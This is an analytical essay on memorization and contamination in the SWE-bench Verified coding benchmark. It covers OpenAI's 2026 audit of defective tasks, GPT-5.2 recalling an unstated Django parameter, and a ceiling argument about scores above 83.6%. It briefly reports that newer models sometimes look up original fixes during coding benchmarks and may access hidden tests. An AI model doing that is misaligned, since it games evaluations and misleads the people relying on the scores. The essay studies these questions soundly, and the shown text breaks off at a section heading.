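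They compared SWE-bench Verified with two other sources. BeetleBox is a large collection of bug reports, from which they took 100 issues each for Ansible, Apache Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain. The first author read these issues and replaced any that were too vague for a developer to act on. SWE-rebench is a benchmark that keeps adding recent tasks, and they used its tasks from January and September 2025. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow, and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar.

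| Task set | Issue only: at least one file | Issue only: all files | With file list: at least one file | With file list: all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 73% | 65% | 84% | 76% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 43% | 12% | 69% | 21% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 35% | 17% | 87% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 34% | 12% | 74% | 28% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues report in their abstract that the models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified and were six times better at finding edited files without any context about the project. Both figures come from the scores for naming every changed file from the issue alone. On that task, the models scored roughly three times higher on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-rebench, and "almost 6 times" higher than on BeetleBox, although the actual scores of 65% and 12.2% give a ratio of 5.3.

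These ratios reflect the size of the fixes more than memory. If a model finds each relevant file with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it will find all the files in 60% of one-file tasks but in only 22% of three-file tasks (0.6³ = 0.216). More than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified change a single file (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *RepoMirage*). BeetleBox fixes seem to change more. Even when given the list of files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file in 69% of BeetleBox tasks and every correct file in 21%.

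Scores for finding at least one file avoid this problem. If anything, they favour the benchmarks with larger fixes, where a model has more correct files to find. On this measure, the gap narrows to 73% against 43% on BeetleBox, a ratio of 1.7.

Part of this remaining gap comes from how BeetleBox was built. In *BLAZE*, Chakraborty, Alfadel and Nagappan (2024) removed issues that mentioned the faulty file, whereas Prathifkumar and colleagues used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including those that mention it. In the earlier draft of *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, filtering out such issues lowered the same two Claude models' scores on Verified by nine or ten points.

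SWE-bench's files may also be easier to find. Chakraborty and colleagues tested BugLocator, an older search tool that compares the words in a bug report with those in the code and has no training data to memorize. It ranked a correct file first for 10% of SWE-bench tasks and 6% of BeetleBox tasks, again a ratio of 1.7. The comparison is rough because their BeetleBox figures cover five programming languages, while Prathifkumar and colleagues used only Python projects. Still, it means a gap of this size can arise without memorization.

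The January tasks from SWE-rebench make a better comparison. With the file list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file in 87% of them, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, so the right files can't have been much harder to find. Without the list, its score fell to 35% on the January tasks but only to 73% on Verified. Either it knew the layout of SWE-bench's projects, or it remembered the tasks. The experiment doesn't show which, because SWE-rebench differs from Verified in both its projects and the age of its issues.

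### Innocent explanations for a correct path

In a test by Prathifkumar and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named a correct file for about a third of the issues from September 2025, after the model's release. It drew on knowledge of the project, clues in the issue and Python conventions. These results contradict their description of the test as one that should be "logically impossible to solve" from the information in the prompt.

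A longtime contributor to Django could also name the file to change from the text of many Django issues, and people would call that expertise. Prathifkumar and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a model with such expertise should do as well on other popular projects. Their reply depends on all popular projects being equally familiar to the model. Naagarajan's results suggest that familiarity varies widely, and Django, with its very long public history, may be among the most familiar projects. The drop in scores from older to newer issues in the same repositories is harder to explain as expertise, so it is stronger evidence than any comparison between projects.

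Some issues also reveal enough that a model can name the file to change without relying on memory. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of the systems on SWE-bench's leaderboards, cites an earlier review of 251 patches in which the issue contained the complete solution 32.67% of the time. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several issues in SWE-bench Verified that describe the gold patch word for word and list the files to change.

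Issues that name the file to change can distort a comparison, as Naagarajan's figures show. Over all issues, the largest Gemma model scored similarly on the famous projects (43.4%) and the lesser-known ones (38.2%). But 39 of the 102 issues from the lesser-known projects named the file, compared with 10 of the 129 from the famous ones. Among issues that did not name it, the model's score on the famous projects was more than three times its score on the lesser-known ones.

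Liang and colleagues' filter catches the most obvious giveaways, and the gap between old and new issues remained after filtering. But the filter uses simple rules to look for paths and import statements, and an issue can point to a file in other ways. For example, a class name often resembles the name of its file. If older issues contain more of these clues than newer ones, the filtered scores still exaggerate the role of memory.

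Another objection is that every real solver has access to the repository's files, which this test withholds. An agent working on a SWE-bench task can list the files, search them for a word from the issue and open whatever looks relevant, so knowing the path in advance saves it a few steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for finding at least one correct file in SWE-bench Verified rose from 73% to 84% when it was also given a list of file names, and being able to read and search the files should raise it further.

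Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. It may have memorized where to look, but a good programmer with a search command would also often open only one file if the fix concerned a single file and the issue named a function in it.

Finding the right file is also often not enough to solve the task. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent solved only 19% of the newer tasks, although in 48% of them it changed exactly the files that the original developers had changed. Even if every solved task was among those 48%, the agent failed more than half of the tasks in which it edited the right files.

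### From a path to an unstated detail

Any solver can find the path of the faulty file in the repository, and the tests seldom depend on whether it knew the path beforehand. But the solver cannot look up details that the original author chose freely.

In the scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` argument, the links in the user's report include the path of the file to change, so a model can name the file by copying the path from the issue. This does not help the model guess the wording of the warning that the hidden test requires.

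Models also recall the file much more often than they recall the fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) graded the two separately. Each model showed some recall in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the paper reports the share with recalled patch or test content only as above 18%. A high score for naming files is therefore a poor guide to how many arbitrary details a model could supply.

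The two tests that ask for code come closer, but neither was scored in a way that shows whether a model reproduced the exact name or message the hidden tests require. In prefix completion, a model can match one changed passage, perhaps an import, and get the passage with the required name wrong. In function reproduction, an exact warning message accounts for only a few five-token sequences, so a model can miss it and still have a high overlap, or reproduce it in a function that otherwise differs a lot from the original.

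Path recall is more useful for ruling out memorization than for detecting it. A patch begins with the path of the file it changes, so a model that has memorized the whole patch should usually be able to name the file. If a model can't name the file from the issue but then passes a test that requires an arbitrary name, memorization is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because the model may recognize the code once it sees it.

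## The 2026 audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing

Remembering a name or message helps a model most when the tests require it and the task does not state it. OpenAI looked for such tasks among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing, and published its review in February 2026. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

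OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. When one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it again. They found material defects in 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| What the reviewers found | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
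|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce particular implementation details | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check functions the statement does not mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other defects | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All defects | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI says these defects make a task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human. It also says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but only the narrow and wide tests, which account for 75 tasks (54%), clearly fit that description.

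### A missing function name

The tests for the Pylint task, pylint-4551, import the function `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention. The task concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The user's example is a class whose constructor takes an argument written `a: str = None`. The type hint `str` indicates that `a` should be text, which cannot be inferred from the default value `None`. Pyreverse did not use the hint, and the user asked for the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

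A developer could make the code that labels the diagram read the type hint directly. The original contributor instead wrote `get_annotation` in Pyreverse's `utils` module, and the tests import it from there. Without a function of that name in that module, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so a solution can fail even if it produces exactly the diagram the user wanted.

A solver who guesses the name `get_annotation` may still fail. The function also has to be in the right module, and the same line of the test file imports another function, `infer_node`. Python's import error lists only the first name it cannot find, so the original fix may have introduced `infer_node` too, in which case the solver would need to write both.

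### Three issues behind one task statement

The task sympy-18199 concerns a function called `nthroot_mod`. Given numbers *a*, *n* and *p*, it looks for values of *x* that satisfy

*x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*),

meaning that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The user's example has *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17. Both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, so the function should return 0. A short check for this case fixes what the user reported.

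The original pull request also fixed two other issues. According to its description, `nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). This takes much more work. With a prime modulus, the equation *x*² ≡ 1 has at most two solutions, but modulo 15 it has four: 1, 4, 11 and 14. A standard method is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, then combine the results.

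The task statement contains only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI writes that models often correctly fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with their original pull requests and found 12 in which the pull request resolved several issues but the task statement gave only one.

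A pass would mean something different in pylint-4551 than in sympy-18199. To pass pylint-4551, a solver needs the right names, which it might guess or have memorized. The sympy-18199 tests require work that nobody requested, but mathematics largely determines the correct results. A memorized pull request would show a model that this work was needed, but a model might also do it after finding the function's limits and rewriting it properly.

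### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers examined, but some press coverage applied it to the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, which would be 297 tasks.

Those 138 tasks were much more likely than the rest to have defects. OpenAI chose them because o3 had trouble passing their tests, and unfair tests can cause that trouble. Wang and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 of the 500 tasks, or 13.6%. The share was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard systems had solved, compared with 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 systems had solved. Applying the rate for the unsolved tasks to the whole benchmark would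 give 206 mismatches, three times the actual number.

The 13.6% figure covers a different set of defects from OpenAI's count. Its 68 tasks include 30 whose original pull request was itself faulty or incomplete. Only one of the 68 was labeled as having tests that require exact text missing from the issue, whereas OpenAI counted 49 tasks with narrow tests. Wang and colleagues' label covers values such as error messages but would not cover a required function name like `get_annotation`.

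If OpenAI's reviewers judged correctly, at least 82 of the 500 tasks are defective. The 362 tasks outside the audit probably include more, because solvers can pass unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu used language models to look for overspecified tests and flagged 5% of the tasks that nearly all leading systems solve. At that rate, the 362 tasks would include about 18 more defective ones, for a total of about 100, or 20% of the benchmark. This estimate is rough, because the two groups of easy tasks are not the same and the judges were language models.

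OpenAI's audit also left out tasks that o3 solved consistently, so the reviewers never saw any in which o3 regularly supplied an unstated name, whether by guessing or from memory. Those tasks matter for the question of memorization.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%

To estimate the benchmark's error rate for Epoch AI in 2025, Brand and Denain identified 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these by hand for unclear issues and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying this rate to all 85 tasks gives an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. They reached 10% by also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved.

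The choice of tasks explains much of the gap between the 6% and OpenAI's 16.4%, because the 6% counts no defects outside the 85 unsolved tasks. It does not explain the gap between the 10% and the 16.4%. To reach 10% of 500 tasks at a rate of 35%, Brand and Denain must have counted about

0.10 × 500 / 0.35 ≈ 143

tasks as suspect, nearly the same number as OpenAI's 138. The difference lies in the share that each group of reviewers judged defective, 35% or 59.4%. Chance accounts for some of it, since 14 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 50% if the 40 were a random selection.

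Brand and Denain judged tasks strictly, aiming for an upper bound on the error rate. In their example, an issue reports that negative hours fail, and they counted the task as invalid because the tests also check negative minutes. Many programmers would expect a good fix to cover both. Brand and Denain thought the error rate might be closer to 5% under a looser standard, or one that gave more weight to each project's conventions.

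OpenAI had more people read each task, which could raise the count even if everyone applied the same standard. If 59.4% of tasks are defective and a single reader misses 40% of real defects, that reader would find defects in about 36% of tasks, close to Brand and Denain's figure. Six such readers working independently would together miss fewer than 1% of the defects. They would also raise more false alarms, so the final count depends heavily on how strictly the second team checked their flags. OpenAI does not report how many flags that team rejected or how often the six reviewers agreed.

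OpenAI's reviewers may also have had more information. In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space interview published with the audit, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said she believed they could see the models' solutions. When a failed solution looks correct, a reviewer can use it to find the exact line of the test that rejected it.

OpenAI's count is better evidence about the hard tasks, because its reviewers read all 138 rather than extrapolating from 40. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed" but still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%.

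### Why the 2024 developers missed these tasks

In 2024, one severe label was enough to exclude a task, so all three developers must have given pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 a 0 or a 1 for both the issue and the tests. They did so even though OpenAI had warned them in its instructions about both defects (function names missing from the issue and tests that are too broad).

The figures from the two reviews allow a rough estimate of how often developers overlooked defects. About 539 of the 1,699 tasks passed in 2024. If 16.4% of these were defective, all three developers missed the defects in 88 tasks. Even if all 1,160 excluded tasks were also defective, the developers would have missed 88 / 1,248, or about 7%, of the defective tasks. If they worked independently, each would have to overlook about 41% of the defects to produce that result, because 0.41³ ≈ 0.07. If only half of the excluded tasks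 were defective, each developer would have to overlook about 51%.

The defect in pylint-4551 is easy to overlook when reading the original fix next to its tests, because the fix defines `get_annotation` and the tests import it. The defect becomes obvious once someone writes a fix without that function and runs the tests. When Latent Space asked whether OpenAI could have caught these defects in 2024, Watkins similarly said that problems are much easier to find by looking at a very smart agent's best attempt than in the abstract. There were few such attempts to look at in 2024.

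The scale also let developers accept some narrow tests. A label of 1 allowed tests to reject unusual solutions, so a developer who thought that anyone would write a function called `get_annotation` could have chosen a 1 in good faith.

That explanation fits sympy-18199 less well, because the pull request's description lists all three issues. The developers could have read it when they opened the pull request, but someone who focused on the code would have seen a thorough fix with thorough tests.

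Wang and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Gym, a collection that had no equivalent of Verified's 2024 review. Their results suggest that the review was better at removing some defects than others. Tests required exact text missing from the issue in 15.9% of SWE-Gym tasks but only 0.2% of Verified tasks, and pull requests went beyond the issue in 17.6% and 4.4% respectively. Faulty or incomplete pull requests affected about 6% of tasks in both, probably because finding them requires reading later pull requests. The two collections draw on different projects, so not all of the difference is due to the review.

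Mia Glaese, who worked on both reviews at OpenAI, told Latent Space that "maybe we should have done more" in 2024, but maintained that the benchmark was strong at the time. The defects mattered less then. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so the 82 defective ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and the same 82 could account for up to 86% of them.

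### OpenAI stops reporting scores

If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass, the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time of the audit. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI had also got several models to recite parts of the original fixes.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Glaese gave a slightly different account in the interview, saying that the benchmark had begun to measure whether an agent could "correctly guess how to name a specific function". The audit of the 138 tasks fits either account, because its reviewers judged whether the tests were fair, not how models passed them.

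OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, after its own review found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported.

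## GPT-5.2 and the 31 tasks judged almost impossible

OpenAI cites GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks judged almost impossible as part of its case that SWE-bench Verified scores had come to reflect exposure to the benchmark. It says this was among the first signs of contamination it noticed in its models, and gives the task django-14725 as an example.

### A parameter from Django 4.1

A Django *formset* shows several database records on one web page, each in its own form, so that a visitor can edit them together. The issue behind django-14725 is a request for a way to stop a formset from creating new records. Developers had been setting the number of blank forms to zero to prevent this, but a visitor could still create a record by sending extra data to the server.

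The original contributor added a parameter named `edit_only` to the functions that build these formsets. The hidden tests use that name, but the problem statement does not explicitly require it. If a solver adds the same option under another name, Python rejects `edit_only` as an unknown argument and the tests fail.

GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning: "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." It noted that the repository was a development version of Django 4.1, so the parameter might not exist yet, and decided to implement it. OpenAI writes that the model correctly identified 4.1 as the version that introduced the parameter. This slightly overstates what the model did, since it named two candidate versions. Still, GPT-5.2 was clearly recalling the parameter, because it would have had no reason to consider when Django introduced a name it had just made up.

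The name is easier to guess than OpenAI's account suggests, though. According to the issue, formsets offer no way to create an "edit only" view of objects, and writing that phrase as a Python parameter gives `edit_only`. But formsets already had switches named `can_delete` and `can_order`, so a solver who followed that pattern might write `can_add` and fail.

GPT-5.2 therefore remembered the detail, but a solver with no memory of it could also have passed. The evidence of memory in this case comes from the model's reasoning, and the pass adds little to it.

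### Weighing a single pass

OpenAI quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning for just this one task. For the others, the only public evidence is that the model passed. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the model was to pass without relying on memory.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let *M* stand for the case in which the solver had the unstated detail from memory or test access. Then

odds of *M* after the pass = odds of *M* before the pass × P(pass if *M*) / P(pass if not *M*).

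The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. It is large when a solver with the detail would usually pass and a solver without the detail hardly ever would.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *M* has a prior probability of 20%, a solver that has the detail passes 90% of the time, and one that lacks it has a 2% chance of guessing the name. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45, which raises the odds of *M* from 0.25 to 11.25 and its probability to 92%. If a convention in the code makes a correct guess 50% likely, the ratio is only 1.8 and the probability rises to 31%.

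| Chance of guessing the detail | Likelihood ratio | Probability of memory or access after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 92% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

In the last row, a solver passes just as often without the detail as with it, so a pass is no evidence that the solver knew the detail. Django-14725 is probably closer to the third row than to the first because of how its issue is worded.

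A solver also has to write the rest of the fix correctly. If the solver remembers only the name, this requirement lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 45. If the solver remembers the whole fix, the evidence of memory is stronger when the fix is difficult.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If it is 5% instead of 20%, a pass with a 2% chance of guessing correctly raises the probability of *M* to only 70%. The 20% is invented, but it roughly matches the recall tests by Chen and colleagues, who found remembered patch or test content in more than 18% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

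### Several details and repeated attempts

Passing a task that requires several arbitrary details is much stronger evidence, because the chances of guessing each one independently multiply. Suppose the original fix in pylint-4551 introduced both `get_annotation` and `infer_node`, and a solver without memory has a 30% chance of writing the first and a 5% chance of writing the second (these numbers are also invented). If the tests needed only `get_annotation`, a pass would raise the probability of *M* from 20% to 43%. Since the tests need both names, which a solver without memory would guess 1.5% of the time, a pass raises it to 94%.

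Multiplying the probabilities of the individual guesses overstates the evidence when one correct guess makes the next one easier. For example, a solver that guesses the right naming scheme may get three names right from that one guess.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence. A solver that guesses a name 2% of the time will get it at least once in 64 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73.

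A solver that remembers the name will almost certainly pass at least once too. If an observer knows only that at least one of 64 attempts succeeded, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4 instead of 45, and the probability of *M* rises only from 20% to 26%.

The number of successful attempts is more informative. At a 2% chance each, 64 attempts produce one or two passes on average, so 50 passes would rule out luck. However, they would not show whether the model remembered Pylint or followed a naming convention. A model that almost always gives the name `get_annotation` to a function that gets an annotation would pass almost every time without remembering anything about Pylint.

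### How much memory 31 passes would require

OpenAI implies, but does not explicitly state, that all 31 tasks are among the 82 in which its reviewers found defects. If so, GPT-5.2 solved 38% of the defective tasks. A solver with a 2% chance of passing each task per attempt would solve one or two of the 82 with one attempt at each, and about 31 with 24 attempts at each.

If GPT-5.2 had one attempt at each task, a simple model gives the amount of memory needed. Suppose it remembers a share *m* of the 82 tasks and passes 90% of those, and passes the others with an average probability *g*. Then

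0.9*m* + *g*(1 − *m*) = 31 / 82 ≈ 0.378.

If *g* is 2%, GPT-5.2 must have memorized 41% of the tasks, or about 33. If *g* is 20%, it must have memorized about 21. If *g* is 38%, it need not have memorized any. The argument for contamination therefore depends heavily on how often a solver that has never seen the fixes would pass these tasks.

OpenAI has data on how often o3 passed each task, which would help to estimate this. It audited tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A task that o3 passed ten times was not almost impossible, while o3's chance of solving a task it never passed was probably below 5%. These pass rates would be a useful check on the reviewers' judgment, although o3 has some memory of the benchmark and a newer model may be better at guessing. OpenAI has published only the total of 138 tasks, not the pass rates.

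In its account, OpenAI doesn't list the 31 tasks or report how many attempts GPT-5.2 had at each, nor how many of the tasks had narrow tests and how many had wide ones. A list would let outsiders read the tests and judge how arbitrary the required details are. The only example they have is django-14725, which OpenAI presumably picked because the model's reasoning was so explicit, so it may well not be typical.

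### Innocent ways to pass

Convention can make a detail likely even when the task statement doesn't hint at it. For example, pylint-4551 needs `get_annotation` in the `utils` module, which already had a function named `get_visibility`. A solver that puts its new helper there doesn't need much luck to choose the right name. But it still has to choose that module, and the name `infer_node` has no similar precedent.

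The repository may also contain the answer outright, in a file that a reviewer didn't open. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* found that it is easy to misjudge which names already exist in the code if you don't search it. OpenAI's engineers could presumably search the repositories, but an agent will read far more files than a person with many tasks to review.

OpenAI's reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks. At the 35% rate that Brand and Denain found in a similar group, the reviewers would have judged about 48 of the 138 tasks defective instead of 82. That difference of 34 is larger than the 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved. The model is very unlikely to have solved only disputed tasks, but tasks that reviewers disagree about are more likely to be passable than the clear cases.

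A solver may be able to pass the 26 tasks with wide tests by being thorough. For example, the tests for sympy-18199 cover two issues beyond those in the statement. A solver that is good at number theory could pass them by rewriting `nthroot_mod` properly, which is more than the user asked for.

A solver can also fail a task by being too thorough. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark with tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, but its hidden tests often follow a single reference solution. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) that Fable 5.1 failed some ambiguous DeepSWE tasks because it did more than they required, for example by checking inputs and raising errors. More skill does not help a solver work out an author's arbitrary choices, and it may lead the solver to a better solution that fails the tests.

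### Knowing later versions of the library

Knowledge of later Django versions best explains django-14725. Django 4.1 came out in 2022, and its formset documentation describes `edit_only`. A developer who works with a recent version could read the old issue, remember that Django now has a parameter for this, and add it under its current name without having seen the answers.

Whether a task is impossible therefore depends on what the solver already knows. Someone who uses Django every week would know the name `edit_only`, but someone who stopped following Django at version 4.0 would have to guess it from many possible names. A reviewer who judges the task from its statement and the old code would also have to guess, but every current language model has learned from years of later releases.

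GPT-5.2's recall of `edit_only` still counts as memorization, because the model supplied a repository detail that the prompt did not contain. The recall doesn't establish contamination, which would mean the benchmark's tasks, solutions or tests were in the training data, because the model could have learned the detail from release notes and tutorials. OpenAI interprets the reasoning as a sign that the model knew the release notes, yet presents it as evidence of contamination.

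A company can remove copies of SWE-bench from its training data, but it would be strange to train a coding model that doesn't know the current version of Django. The benchmark uses code from an earlier date, and there is no practical way to limit the model's knowledge to that date.

Other details appear in fewer places outside SWE-bench. Django users write `edit_only` in their own programs, so it is widespread. `get_annotation` is an internal helper in a diagram-drawing tool, and hardly anyone outside the Pylint project has a reason to write about it. A model that recalled it would most likely have learned it from Pylint's source code. That would not prove that the model had seen SWE-bench, because later versions of Pylint also contain the function.

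GPT-5.2 may also have had access to the tests. OpenAI doesn't describe the conditions under which GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks, and Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* (2026) reported that newer models sometimes look up the original fixes when working on another coding benchmark. In django-14725, the quoted reasoning suggests that the model relied on memory, because a model that had found the fix would not be unsure about the version.

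### The ceiling argument

If the individual passes are hard to interpret, the total score might still reveal something. Suppose none of the 82 defective tasks can be passed from the information given, and consider an honest solver, one that uses only the task statement, the repository and general programming skill. However capable it is, it can solve at most the other 418 tasks:

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

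A higher score would mean the solver had information from somewhere else. The same subtraction works for any benchmark, including SWE-bench Pro, with a known number of impossible tasks.

Luck raises the ceiling slightly. If the solver passes each of the 82 tasks with an average probability *g*, its expected score is at most

(418 + 82*g*) / 500.

That figure is 83.9% at 2% per task and 91.8% at 50%, so the argument works only if the required details are almost impossible to guess.

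No model had reached the ceiling when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview did so within two months, with a score of 93.9% that Anthropic reported in the model's system card (2026). A commenter under the LessWrong post *claude mythos system card preview* (2026) had thought it clear that the benchmark would saturate well below 100% and wasn't sure such a score was possible.

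Scores kept rising. Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5 in the two models' system card (2026), and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026). Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, listed Opus 5 at 97.0% on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of 1 September 2026, apparently the highest score published up to December 2026. On the same leaderboard, 17 of 88 entries are above 83.6%.

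Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it no longer tests new models on it, and Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card for Fable 5.1. Models released since then may never receive a comparable score.

The last column below gives the minimum number of the 82 defective tasks each model could have solved, assuming it solved all 418 others.

| Model | Score | Reported by | Fewest of the 82 solved |
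|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic | about 52 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic | about 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | Vals AI | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | Vals AI | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI | 67 |

### What a score of 97% proves

Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing 15 tasks, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. By the same reasoning, it solved at least 34 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests.

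On average, Opus 5 must have had a chance of roughly 75% or more of passing tasks that were supposed to be almost impossible. Luck cannot explain the result, because even a solver with a 50% chance on each of the 82 tasks would pass 41 on average and would practically never reach 67. Repeated attempts cannot explain it either, because Anthropic's 96.0% is an average over five trials.

The score therefore means that either at least some of the 82 tasks could be passed from the information given or Opus 5 used other information, but it doesn't show which. If many of the required details were guessable, an honest solver could score 97%. If they were arbitrary, Opus 5 got them from memory, knowledge of later versions or access to the tests.

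The problem remains even with a lower estimate of the number of defective tasks. Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10% would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. To score 97%, a model has to solve at least 35 defective tasks if there are 50, or at least 10 if there are 25. But Brand and Denain judged tasks strictly, so it is less surprising for a model to pass some of these.

To check whether Mythos Preview had memorized solutions, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each of its patches with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorization. Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent solver would produce. It then removed the suspicious tasks and recalculated the scores. Anthropic's reference setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, and this reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage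 points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

But Anthropic also noticed that Mythos Preview did about as well on the suspicious tasks as on the rest, while two older models did worse on them. It says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks. Anthropic's conclusion also concerns the gap between two models' scores, and both models may have memorized many of the same fixes, which would raise both scores without widening the gap.

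In this kind of comparison, a match on a name that narrow tests require adds no evidence beyond the pass itself, because every passing patch contains that name, whether the solver guessed, inferred or remembered it. Similarities that the tests don't require, such as the exact wording of a comment, are more useful because a solver has no reason to match them. Each one multiplies the odds as described above.

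One of Anthropic's examples shows that a model can combine skill and memory in a single attempt. Mythos Preview devised, built and tested its own solution. At the end it seemed to recall the original fix, and its patch reproduced the exact helper functions of the reference solution. Anthropic does not say whether the hidden tests use these functions. If they do, the model needed its memory to pass them, even though it had already repaired the software by itself. Otherwise, it would probably have passed without the memory.

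The results by difficulty are also suggestive. According to Vals AI, GPT-5.2 solved 89% of the tasks that the 2024 reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes and 38% of those expected to take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved 97% and 100%, as well as all three tasks in the longest band. An honest solver should do somewhat worse on long tasks, because a longer fix involves more choices that the tests can constrain. But only 45 tasks were expected to take more than an hour, and if DeepSeek's 18 failures fell at random among the 500 tasks, there would be an almost one in five chance that none fell among those 45. Opus 5, which has the higher total, solved 90% of the one-to-four-hour tasks.

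A model can remember dozens of fixes and still score below the 83.6% ceiling if it fails enough ordinary tasks. GPT-5.2, which solved the 31 tasks, scored 75.8% on the Vals AI leaderboard. Results on the 82 tasks alone would be a much more sensitive test of memorization, but OpenAI's account of the audit does not list those tasks.

The conditions of a run can narrow down the explanations for a score above the ceiling. Vals AI describes its sandboxes as isolated but does not say whether a model inside one could reach the internet or the repository's later history. Epoch AI blocks network access in its own runs and deletes all history after the date of the original issue. A model that scored above the ceiling under Epoch AI's conditions probably would not have had access to the tests. The remaining explanations would be memory, knowledge of later versions and mistaken labels.

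## Asking models to recite the fix, and renaming the repository

Passing a task is only indirect evidence that a model remembers the fix, so OpenAI also tried to get models to recite the fixes without access to the code. It questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI concedes that these three models probably differ in ability. It left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

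Another model, GPT-5, asked the questions and had 15 turns per task to draw out details. It was given the task's ID, statement, gold patch and tests. It could change the question, the general instructions or the *prefill*, a few opening words that the tested model has to continue as if it had written them. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given them away in its questions, so a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff then manually reviewed the cases they published.

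### Three recited patches

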